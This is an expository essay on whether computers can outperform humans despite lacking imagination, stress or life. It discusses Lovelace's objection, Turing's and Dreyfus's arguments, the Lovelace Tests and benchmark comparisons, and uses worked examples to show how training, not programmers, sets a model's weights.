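# Can a Machine Without Imagination, Stress or Life Outperform Humans?

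## The argument and its terms

Before anyone had built an electronic computer, people were already asking whether a machine could match humans at intellectual work. Ada Lovelace gave a sceptical answer in the 1840s, when she wrote about a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, and philosophers and engineers have debated the question since. Artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, has also made the question practical. Many people still think computers cannot surpass humans because they only follow settings that programmers chose, cannot imagine, never feel strain or tiredness, and are not alive.

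Those who hold this view usually put it in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has six steps:

1. A computer does only what its program specifies.
2. So it cannot imagine or originate anything.
3. It feels no stress or fatigue.
4. It is not alive.
5. Outperforming humans requires what the computer lacks.
6. So a computer cannot outperform humans.

Premises 1 to 4 describe the machine. Premise 5 is about the work, and people nearly always leave it out.

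### Program, model and training

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) explains the idea by comparison with a human computer. "Computer" was once the job title of a person who did calculations by following a book of fixed rules, with no authority to depart from them. A digital computer keeps its rules in memory, in what Turing called a "table of instructions", and a control unit works through them in order. One instruction might add the number in one memory location to the number in another and store the result. Another might skip to a different part of the table if a certain number is zero, which lets a program repeat a step or choose between two courses.

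In a payroll program, a programmer writes every rule and picks every number, such as the tax rate. A rule or value that someone chooses by hand is a setting. Most of what people now call AI is still a program on a digital computer, but its programmers write only a general recipe for arithmetic. The program takes in numbers that represent a text or a picture, combines them with a very large store of other numbers, and outputs numbers that represent an answer. The stored numbers are called weights, or parameters, and the recipe and its weights together are called a model.

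The model's weights start out more or less random, and a separate program, not a programmer, adjusts them. It feeds the model some examples, scores the output, changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. This process is called training, and the score is called the training objective. A language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is first trained to predict the next piece of a text. Turing counted only digital computers as machines in his discussion, and that definition also suits this argument. A machine here is a digital computer running a program, whether a person wrote its rules or training produced them.

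### The fifth premise

Even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, the conclusion does not follow without premise 5. A similar argument about a crane would have the same problem. A crane does only what its operator's levers make it do, has no muscles, never tires and is not alive. Nobody concludes from this that a weightlifter can outlift it, because nobody thinks that lifting requires muscles. That conclusion would need a further claim about what lifting requires.

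Premise 5 is a good deal more plausible for intellectual work than for lifting. It is hard to see how anyone could find a new proof without imagining something, in some sense of "imagining". If imagining means having a felt mental picture, computers plausibly do not do it, but it is much less obvious that finding a proof requires it. If it means supposing something that may not be so and working out what would follow, finding a proof plainly requires it, but the claim that computers cannot do it looks doubtful. The argument works only if both premises are true in the same sense of the word. The meanings of "originate" and "stress" can shift between premises in the same way.

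Turing addressed many claims of this kind, which he called arguments from various disabilities. Each says that machines may do everything mentioned so far but will never do X, where X might be having a sense of humour, learning from experience, doing something really new or enjoying strawberries and cream. He remarked that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which served a very limited purpose and was useless for even a slightly different one. That would explain the confidence behind premises 1 and 2. He was tempted to answer the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes with "Are they any the worse for that?" He went on to treat the complaint more sympathetically, but it is fair to ask the same question of anybody who only lists what computers lack.

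Turing also noticed that describing a method by which a machine could do one of these supposedly impossible things seldom impressed the objector, because the method, being mechanical, seemed "rather base". In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call the modern form of this reaction mechanistic chauvinism. A mechanistic chauvinist takes any substantive difference between how a model and a human solve a problem as evidence that the model has no general competence, even where it does as well as people or better. In their example, a model that had memorised a giant table of sums would not be competent at addition, since it would fail on any sum outside the table. A model that had learned a general procedure would be competent, even if no human adds that way. It is reasonable to ask about a machine's method because the method affects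 whether success will carry over to new cases, but this is a separate question from whether the method resembles ours.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against including physical material in the definition of an ability. If being made of living cells is part of what "reasoning" means, no silicon machine can reason, and no experiment could bear on the question. A defender of Premise 5 may do the same by saying that whatever the machine did, it was not *really* proving or composing, because no living imagination was involved. This protects the premise from counterexamples, but the premise then no longer addresses the original question of who would produce the better proof.

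The gap is clearest with stress, because people treat its absence as both an advantage and a defect. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not get nervous. A program that checks invoices works as well at four in the morning as at noon. In such cases, the absence of stress looks like an advantage. But others argue that a machine that feels no pressure has nothing at stake, so it will not care enough to get the answer right or to keep going when the work gets hard.

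Larry Hauser, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who denies that computers think because they lack feelings must give a reason to believe that thought is inseparable from feeling. If anything, passion has traditionally been seen as the enemy of reason. In Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, a bounty hunter raises a version of the complaint when he reflects that androids tend to give up when someone presses them too far. Hauser replies that some people also give up under pressure.

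*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a working forecaster, gives an example from forecasting. Language models lack the tacit knowledge of how things tend to go that people pick up from living, and the forecaster once thought this a reason to doubt that they could compete. The forecaster now thinks that human judgement often substitutes for analysis that people have no time to do, and that a machine fast enough to do the analysis has less need of the substitute. If that is right, the machine does lack something, but the task needs it much less than people supposed, which can only be learned by studying the task as well as the machine.

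### What it means to outperform

Outperforming humans means doing better than a stated group of people on a stated task, under stated conditions and at a stated cost. If a claim omits any of these, the same machine can count as both better and worse than humans.

The task matters because the abilities of current models are uneven. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual problems, such as counting the regions in an image. The best model solved 10.6 percent of them, while three human participants averaged 96.1 percent. Results can also differ within a single field, such as forecasting. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election. On conditional questions, such as how that party's victory would change the chance of a stock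 market crash, the experts it consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction.

Whether a machine outperforms humans can depend solely on which humans it is compared with. In 2025 an OpenAI model entered the final of the AtCoder World Tour, a contest in Japan for the world's best competitive programmers. Everyone had ten hours and identical hardware to find the best approximate solution to a problem too hard to solve exactly. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reported that the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won with about 1.81 trillion points and the model came second with about 1.65 trillion. The model therefore outperformed the typical finalist but not the best one. In 2026 the choice of comparison group made no difference, because OpenAI's entry beat every finalist in both divisions, according to Understanding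 AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

Researchers choose different human comparison groups. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would use a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. It would report the share of that sample that a system beats, so a system above the median would outperform at least half of these adults. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, uses a much higher standard. At least two people from a group of 24 with directly relevant research experience attempted each task, and only the best attempt was kept as the standard.

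Either group could produce a headline about AI beating humans, but the two headlines would mean very different things. For this reason *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, requires developers who compare a model with people to state how many took part and their qualifications. The number of participants matters for the visual problems above, where the human average comes from three people. That is enough to establish a gap that wide, but not to show how well people in general would do.

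Test conditions can mislead in less obvious ways. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across several nested clauses. The researcher A. K. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with more deeply nested clauses than the people had been given.

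Tools raise a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues would give people and machines the same instructions and the same access to external tools, and would test an AI system together with its built-in tools. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Built-in tools don't undermine a claim about outperforming, as long as readers know which side had them. Burnell and colleagues also want speed recorded, since a system that fixes a programming fault in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

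Whether a machine is worth using in place of a human also depends on its cost. The company Sakana AI entered an agent in another AtCoder contest, where it finished ahead of all 804 human participants and used about $1,300 of computing. If the agent had cost a thousand times as much, it would have ranked the same, but hardly anyone would have had a reason to use it instead of a good programmer.

### Doing and experiencing

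All of this concerns what a machine does. Whether it experiences anything while doing it is a separate question. The popular argument conflates the two, because "imagination" and "stress" can each mean something a system does or something it feels.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth gives separate working definitions of intelligence and consciousness. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, borrowing the formula "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there probably is for a bat and probably is not for a stone. Any experience counts, not only emotion. Under these definitions, a system could in principle behave intelligently and experience nothing, or the reverse. Seth argues that consciousness depends on being alive, a view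 he can hold without denying that computers can behave intelligently.

He does allow that consciousness might in practice be useful, or even necessary, for some forms of intelligence. A defender of premise 5 would do well to start from this possibility, because it turns a remark about the machine's inner life into a prediction that a machine without experience will keep failing at some task. If a machine later succeeds at that task, then either the task did not need experience or the machine had it, and in either case the argument fails for that task.

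Turing had made much the same distinction in 1950. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Typing kept the interrogator from judging by looks or voice. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

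The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had recently declared that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that if the only way to know whether a machine thinks is to be the machine, the same is true of another man, yet people politely assume that everyone thinks. He granted that there was some mystery about consciousness but did not believe that anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

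Turing's game tests whether a machine can pass for a person, not whether it can outperform one. A machine that did every sum instantly and correctly would give itself away, so Turing expected a successful player to make arithmetical mistakes on purpose. A machine could therefore be better than people at many things and still lose. His decision to leave consciousness out of the scoring does carry over to the question of outperforming, though the AtCoder judges did not need to make that decision because they scored programs.

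Some activities require experience by definition. A machine that feels nothing cannot enjoy strawberries and cream, and if comforting a friend means sharing the friend's grief, it cannot do that either, however well it chooses its words. Premise 5 is true of these activities because of how we describe them. But a reader can tell that a proof is sound from the proof alone, without knowing what, if anything, it was like to find it.

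## The objection that a machine only follows its rules

The first two premises of the popular argument go back to a paragraph that Ada Lovelace published in 1843. She had translated an article about the Analytical Engine, Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, and added long notes of her own. The engine was to take its instructions from punched cards, which weavers already used to make looms weave patterns. In Note G of *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing later called this "Lady Lovelace's Objection", though she wrote it to warn readers against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. She added that people who overrate a novelty tend to undervalue it once they are disappointed.

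Elsewhere in the notes, though, she thought the engine might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a form it could handle. She also insisted that people didn't need to know an answer for the engine to find it, only which operations it should perform. Her example was the motion of the Moon, which astronomers described with about 295 calculated coefficients. Their published calculations disagreed on the sign of 14 of these, and only 101 of the rest matched exactly. The engine would eliminate computational errors. People could even invent arbitrary mathematical laws and have it deduce results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected little practical use from that.

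Lovelace did not believe that the engine would produce only results that people had foreseen. But she denied that it had any power of "anticipating" mathematical truths, by which she seems to have meant discovering relations that nobody had given it the means to work out.

The physicist Douglas Hartree quoted Lovelace's remark in 1949, but wrote that it did not rule out building electronic equipment that would "think for itself", perhaps with something like a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. He considered it an open and exciting question whether this could be done. He said only that the machines built or planned in her time did not seem to have this ability.

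### Turing's replies

Turing agreed with Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that the Analytical Engine could think for itself, but he thought it might in a sense have had that ability anyway, because digital computers are universal. A digital machine moves between separate states, and a table can list what it will do in each. Turing's example was a wheel that clicks round through three positions, stops when somebody works a lever, and lights a lamp in one of the positions. A general-purpose computer with the wheel's table can calculate what the wheel would do and give the same output. It can do this for far more complicated machines too, if it has enough memory and speed.

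So if any digital machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have done so with the right cards and enough storage. The objector therefore has to show that no possible program could originate anything, including programs nobody has thought of yet. The argument does not show that any machine does originate anything.

Some people object that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied with the saying that there is nothing new under the sun. He asked who can be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles. He said this reply would parry the objection "for a moment", which seems about right. It shows that a very strict standard of novelty would exclude people as well as machines, but an objector can accept that and look for a looser standard that only people meet.

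Turing preferred to discuss the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could contradict it from experience. Machines surprised him "with great frequency". Often he had hurriedly worked out what to expect, assuming for instance that the voltage was the same in two places, and had forgotten the assumption by the time he saw the result. He expected a critic to say that such surprises came from his own creative mental act and were no credit to the machine. Turing answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

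He suspected that the claim rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians were particularly prone, the assumption that when a mind learns a fact, it sees all the fact's consequences at once. If that were true, anyone who wrote a program would already know everything it could ever do, and there would be no merit in working anything out. But a person can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still not know what to play on the tenth move.

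Near the end of his paper, Turing returned to Lovelace's objection with an analogy. A machine might be like a piano string, which sounds when the hammer strikes it and then falls silent. A person puts in an idea, the machine responds, and nothing more happens. In a large enough atomic pile, however, a single neutron from outside can start a disturbance that keeps growing. Turing thought that a few human minds were like this and could develop a whole theory from one idea. He asked whether a machine could do the same, but admitted that the analogy was no argument. He said more about a "child machine" that would learn from a teacher, and Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that learning machines mattered to Turing as an answer to Lovelace.

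### Specified steps and foreseen results

Lovelace wrote that the engine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. In a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), Turing noted that the rest of her passage makes it easy to misread this as saying that the engine can do only what we know how to order it to perform, which he thought was false. A machine can do only what we order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but we may give the orders without knowing what will come of them. Similarly, a gardener can grow a plant from a seed without knowing anything about germination.

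When people say that a computer does only what its programmers told it to do, they may mean that the program specifies every step, or that somebody foresaw or intended every result. A small program based on one of Turing's examples shows the difference. It searches for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits.

1. Start with 51.
2. Add up the digits of the number and square the total.
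3. If the answer equals the number, print the number and stop.
4. Otherwise, add 1 to the number. If it is now 200, stop. If not, go back to step 2.

The digits of 51 add up to 6, and 6 squared is 36, not 51, so the program moves on to 52. It fails thirty times before it reaches 81, whose digits add up to 9. Since 9 squared is 81, it prints 81 and stops. The programmer specified every step, but 81 appears nowhere in the instructions, and a person could write them without knowing whether such a number exists.

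A programmer can just as easily write a version that does something nobody wants. Suppose the programmer hopes to find another solution, so changes the starting number to 82 and removes the upper limit. The program will run until someone switches it off, because there are no more solutions. (The digits of a four-digit number add up to at most 36, and 36 squared is 1,296, so no four-digit solution can be larger than that. Longer numbers are always larger than the square of their digit sum. That leaves the 27 squares from 100 to 1,296, and none of them works.) The programmer specified every step the program takes but didn't intend an endless search. Programmers call this a bug, and they spend much of their working time dealing with bugs.

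The claim about steps is therefore true of any working computer. Even a program that uses random numbers follows an instruction to draw them. The claim about results is false, and a four-line program is enough to disprove it. Premise 2, that a computer cannot originate anything, looks obvious only to someone who has moved from the first claim to the second without noticing.

An objector may reply that 81 was already implicit in the rules, so any credit belongs to the person who wrote them. Turing considered this objection in his talk, and said that if a program did something interesting that we had not anticipated, he would be "inclined to say" that the machine had originated something. One need not agree with him about 81 to see that being implicit in the rules is not enough to rule out originality. Every theorem of Euclidean geometry is implicit in Euclid's axioms in the same sense, and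 we still credit geometers with original work.

### Is surprise enough?

Turing's reply about surprise is probably his weakest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci called it "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They argued that computers do things we did not intend because we are not clever or careful enough, or because the hardware fails, and that in none of these cases should we say the computer originated something. Someone who is bad at arithmetic might be surprised by a pocket calculator every day, but only because they can't work out the answers themselves.

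The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix makes a related criticism in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), using the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo once played a move, now known as move 37, whose value no expert had anticipated. Delacroix accepts that this was a different sort of surprise from Turing's mistakes about voltages, because it forced experts to reconsider their understanding of the game. But a rainbow can also fill people with wonder without originating anything. In *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, Delacroix grants AlphaGo only "operational" autonomy, the kind a pupil has after mastering long division. On this view, originating something takes "creative" autonomy, the ability to interpret people's shared expectations and challenge them while still making sense to those people.

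Delacroix is right that a result can be surprising without being original. An original work can also be predictable, as when a composer's oldest friend guesses every turn of a new song. But if a result surprises the people who know the program and its subject best, and they have not been careless, that is good evidence that nobody foresaw it. This is enough to refute the claim Turing was answering, that a machine produces only results that somebody foresaw.

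Delacroix's stricter standard is also hard to use in defence of premise 5. By that standard, move 37 was not original because it was one of the many moves that the rules of Go allow, but so is every move that a human champion makes. If playing brilliantly within the rules takes only operational autonomy, then a machine could be the best Go player in the world without originating anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a more ordinary standard. People originate something in nearly every conversation, because they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. If that is what "originate" means, then Turing's typed conversations are a good test for it, and current chatbots routinely originate things. Anyone who denies that chatbots do so needs a standard higher than ordinary conversation but not so high that most people fail it.

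### The Lovelace Tests

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed a standard of their own, which they called the Lovelace Test. It concerns a machine, its human designer, and something that the machine produces. The machine passes if three conditions hold:

- It produces the output.
- It does so through a process that it can repeat, and not because of a fluke hardware error.
- The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output by appealing to its architecture, its stored knowledge and its core functions.

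This test is harder to pass than a test of surprise. A designer who is astonished by a result can study the program, and if that explains the result, the machine has failed. The search for 81 fails at once. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that every machine must fail, because anyone with the resources to build it could also explain it, given enough time. Even if the machine learns, one could work out what data must have led to the output.

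Whether that is so depends on how detailed an explanation must be, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the test doesn't specify this. No human can explain in full detail how a long and complex program arrived at its output, so if full detail is required, passing is easy. If a rough outline is enough (it took the input, processed it and produced an answer), every machine fails, but so does every person, since the same outline describes us. The same ambiguity applies to today's language models, whose makers can explain how training works and what arithmetic the model performs, but usually not why it produced one metaphor rather than another.

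Suppose that a program writes a fine poem and passes the Lovelace Test because nobody can explain how it did so. If somebody works it out ten years later, the program would then fail the third condition, even though the poem and the process that produced it have not changed. We would still credit a human poet with her poem if neuroscientists explained how she wrote it. Passing the test would show only that a machine's designers do not understand it well enough to explain a particular output. That is worth knowing, especially for anyone relying on the designers to predict what the machine will do.

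Riedl's revision drops the designer. A human evaluator names a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and sets any number of requirements for it. Riedl's example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and the girl saves the world with help from a talking cat. The machine passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result is a work of the named type and meets the requirements. A referee who knows the art form can veto requirements that would be unrealistic for an average person. The work need not be beautiful or better than an unskilled human could manage.

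To compare machines, each evaluator starts with one requirement and adds another every round until the machine fails. Riedl's score is the round in which the machine failed, averaged over all the evaluators. A machine that failed in rounds 4, 6 and 8 with three evaluators would score 6. There is no pass mark. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that a practical drawback of the test is the massive amount of human work it needs, and calls the original Lovelace Test "rather abstract".

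In 2014 no story generator could pass Riedl's test, and most needed a person to describe the story's world in advance. Current chatbots can write Riedl's talking-cat story easily and would get well into the later rounds. Riedl thought that passing would be evidence of intelligence, because making up a story draws on common sense, planning and an understanding of other people's minds. It would also be evidence against the idea that programmers must foresee what a machine produces, because the evaluator invents the requirements on the spot and may choose them to make the machine fail. But Riedl required only amateur-level stories, so passing would not show that a machine outperforms any professional writer.

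### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Some people reverse the objection and argue that humans cannot be machines because we do not follow rules. Turing called this the argument from informality of behaviour. In his example, a driver has a rule to stop at red and go at green, but a fault makes both lights come on together. Stopping is perhaps safest, but it may cause difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules to cover every eventuality, even for traffic lights.

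Turing rejected the inference that men cannot be machines because no definite set of rules governs their lives. As he reconstructed the argument, anyone who lived entirely by a fixed set of rules would be a mere machine, but nobody lives that way, so nobody is a machine. The same reasoning would show that Rex is not a dog because all poodles are dogs and Rex is not a poodle. Rex may be a spaniel, and a man without such rules may be some other sort of machine. Turing called the error an undistributed middle, though logic textbooks would now usually call it denying the antecedent.

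Turing thought that a confusion between two kinds of rule helped to hide the slip in the argument. Rules of conduct are precepts such as "Stop if you see red lights", which a person can be aware of and act on. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". If we replace rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, the logic improves, because any machine must have such laws. But then there is no reason to believe the premise that people have none. Although we can see that nobody has a complete set of rules of conduct, we cannot conclude the same about laws of behaviour, because we can find such laws only by scientific observation and could never say that we had searched enough.

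Turing used a program he had set up on the Manchester computer to show how little a failed search for laws of behaviour would prove. The program used only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another number within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. Trying every number would take more than 600 million years at two seconds each. Turing had written the program's complete laws of behaviour himself, but an observer without access to them might have concluded that there were none.

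The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people and machines look much alike here if we ask the same question about both. If we ask what they *will* do, laws determine the answer for both in a deterministic world, and in a world with real chance, a machine can use chance too. If we ask what they *ought* to do, it is hard to see why a complete set of rules should exist for machines when none exists for us. If both lights came on, a self-driving car with Turing's two traffic rules would do what its program determined, but that would not make its action right.

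### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a stronger argument from the same material. He argued that skilled people cope with situations for which no one can write the rules, so a computer running written rules will fall behind them, whether or not people are themselves machines. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, begins with AI's record up to then. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program that Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and researchers still could not get a program to choose the right word from its context.

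Dreyfus thought that these failures had a common cause, which he explained most clearly for chess. A program must look ahead through possible moves and replies, and their number grows exponentially. Programmers therefore added heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which moves to ignore. But every heuristic they had found either excluded some good moves or left too many moves to examine. Newell once suggested that a program should occasionally look at moves that sacrifice the queen. Dreyfus answered that it should look at them when a sacrifice would be *relevant*, and nobody had a rule for deciding when it was.

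Human players seemed to manage without one. Dreyfus examined a transcript of a player thinking aloud, who first noticed that one of the opponent's rooks was undefended and only then worked through particular moves. Dreyfus called the first activity "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". The best evidence suggested that a player considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, so the player could hardly have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus proposed that the rest of the board had guided the player's attention from the edge of awareness, just as we may notice a ticking clock only when it stops. He asked why a player who had found the rook by rapid unconscious counting would switch to slow conscious counting just when things became interesting.

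Dreyfus found the same gap in programs that solved logic problems. Newell, Shaw and Simon had improved one of theirs by having it plan with the "essential" operations and leave the "inessential" ones for later. But they had sorted the twelve operations themselves, into eight essential and four inessential. Dreyfus thought that recognizing what is essential was the part of the problem that required insight, and that the programmers had done it before the program started. He concluded that whole areas of intelligent activity were beyond digital computers, and that progress there would have to wait for machines "of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

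The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, replied in a 1968 memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". He accused Dreyfus of misrepresenting the researchers he quoted and of mistaking the shortcomings of particular programs for limits on what computers could do. Dreyfus had lost a chess game in 1967 to Mac Hack, an MIT program, which gave Papert's argument some support. Dreyfus could fairly say that he had been describing the programs of 1965, but his critics could fairly reply that a limit he described had lasted only two years.

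Papert's complaint about particular programs is the important one. Almost all the programs Dreyfus criticized used heuristics that people had written by hand. He knew of exceptions, such as a pattern-recognition program that generated and evaluated some of its own operations, but he thought it too lacked the flexibility of human perception. His argument has held up rather well against hand-written rules, above all for language, where decades of work on them never produced a program that could translate as well as a good human translator.

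This does not show that computers could not do these things, and they have since done them in two ways. Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by counting out, examining positions at a speed no human could approach. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess, but a machine that could examine enough positions did not have to play as they do. Language models choose words by context very well, and they run on ordinary digital computers. Turing's distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour is useful here. Engineers wrote the instructions for a model's arithmetic, and the computer follows them at every step, much as a body follows laws of behaviour. But nobody wrote, or needed to write, a rule of conduct telling the model which facts are relevant to the meaning of an ambiguous word. Dreyfus had good reasons to think that nobody could write such a rule.

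## How a learning machine comes by rules nobody wrote

A language model can usually distinguish "bank" meaning a riverside from "bank" meaning a business, though no programmer wrote a rule for this. Training produced this ability by adjusting the model's weights. People who hear this often still conclude that programmers decided what the model would do, perhaps partly because engineers also call the weights "parameters", which sound like things a person sets.

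### The two senses of "parameter"

In machine learning, "parameter" usually means a weight, though elsewhere it usually means a setting, such as the temperature of an oven. Some engineers call settings "hyperparameters" to avoid confusion, but even experts use "parameter" for both. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call their network's weights its parameters, but they also use the word for two numbers that they set by hand. One controls how strongly training discourages large weights, and the other controls how much chance affects the program's choice of moves.

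This ambiguity can make a bad argument look sound:

1. Programmers choose a program's parameters.
2. A language model consists mostly of parameters, billions of them.
3. So programmers chose most of what is in a language model.

Step 1 is true of settings and step 2 is true of weights. If we use those two words instead, we can't conclude anything from these steps about who chose the weights.

*Against Machine Originality* (Fung, 2025), a student essay defending Lovelace's objection, seems to make this slip. Fung first says that programmers select a learning machine's parameters, training materials and feedback, which is true if "parameters" means settings. Fung later says that the design, parameters and feedback that humans program into a machine fully determine its learning. That is true only if the parameters include at least the random weights that training starts from, and nobody chooses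 those.

### Training a model with one weight

A small example shows where a weight comes from. Suppose a model predicts y by multiplying x by a single weight, w. In its only training example, x is 2 and y should be 6. The weight starts at 1, so the model predicts 2, which is 4 too low.

The training program scores this prediction by its squared error, the difference between the prediction and the right answer multiplied by itself, which here is 16. It then works out the slope, or how fast the squared error changes as w increases. The squared error is (wx − y)², and calculus gives its slope as 2x(wx − y). With these numbers, the slope is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. A negative slope means that increasing w will reduce the error, so the program moves w in the opposite direction to the slope, by a tenth of the slope's size:

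new w = w − 0.1 × slope = 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6

The 0.1 is a setting called the step size. The program then does the same thing again, starting from 2.6.

| w | Prediction | Squared error | Slope | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 | 2.6 |
| 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 | 2.92 |
| 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 | −0.64 | 2.984 |
| 2.984 | 5.968 | 0.001 | −0.128 | 2.9968 |

Each step cuts the distance between w and 3 to a fifth of what it was. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent because "gradient" means slope and each step moves w downhill.

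The programmer wrote the update rule, chose the starting weight and the step size, and supplied the example, but never wrote the 3. If y had been 10 in the example, the same program would have approached 5. The step size affects whether the program finds the answer, but not what the answer is. With a step size of 0.25, w would jump between 1 and 5 forever, and with a larger one it would get further from 3 every time.

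This programmer could easily have divided 6 by 2 and written the 3 by hand, but that stops being true as models grow. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, has about eight billion weights, and a person who read one every second would need about 250 years to get through them. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model outputs a probability for every possible next piece. The less probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, the worse its score. The program then calculates a slope for each weight, moves each weight slightly, and goes on to more text.

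The one-weight model has a single best weight, which a person can see. In a language model, the best value for each weight depends on all the others, and training runs that start from different random weights end with different final weights. Nobody could say in advance what the four-billionth weight should be, or even what it is for.

### Turing's child machine

Turing came to the idea of a learning machine partly by estimating how long it would take to write the whole program by hand. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he thought, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write a program that could play his imitation game, if they never had to discard any work. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism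 and lots of blank sheets, because then the first program might be fairly easy to write.

Turing did not expect to find a good child machine on the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it.

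The teacher would use punishment signals to make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and reward signals to make it more likely. Turing pointed out that rewards and punishments defined this way do not presuppose that the machine has feelings. He also recognized that such signals carry very little information. In his example, a child who could learn the poem "Casabianca" only by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. He therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give the machine orders in some language as well. Gradient descent partly overcomes the lack of information in a different way, by using a single score to compute a separate correction for every weight.

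Turing expected some readers to find a learning machine paradoxical. A machine's rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, so they can never change, and it is hard to see how the machine could learn. He answered that the rules that change are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity", and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Presumably he meant that the Constitution says how Congress makes laws, and can stay the same while Congress passes and repeals them.

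In the one-weight model, the update rule, "subtract a tenth of the slope from w", stays the same at every step, while the model's prediction rule changes from "multiply by 1" to "multiply by 2.6" to "multiply by 2.92". The first premise of the popular argument, that a computer does only what its program specifies, is true of the update rule. It doesn't follow that anyone specified the prediction rule the model ends up using.

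Turing thought that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In an ordinary calculation, by contrast, the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher's ignorance made it seem strange to Turing to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. By 1950, though, he had experimented with only one child machine, and he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

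### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, produced a more convincing example in the 1950s, a program that played checkers (draughts) and improved with practice. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who had programmed it in only 8 or 10 hours of playing time.

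The program looked ahead, usually at least three moves, and scored each position it reached. It then worked backwards to find the best move, assuming the opponent would always choose whatever was worst for the program. The score came from a formula with 16 terms. Each term measured a feature of the board, such as how freely one side could move compared with the other, and the program multiplied it by a number representing how much that feature mattered. Samuel called the features "parameters", a third use of the word, and the multipliers served as weights.

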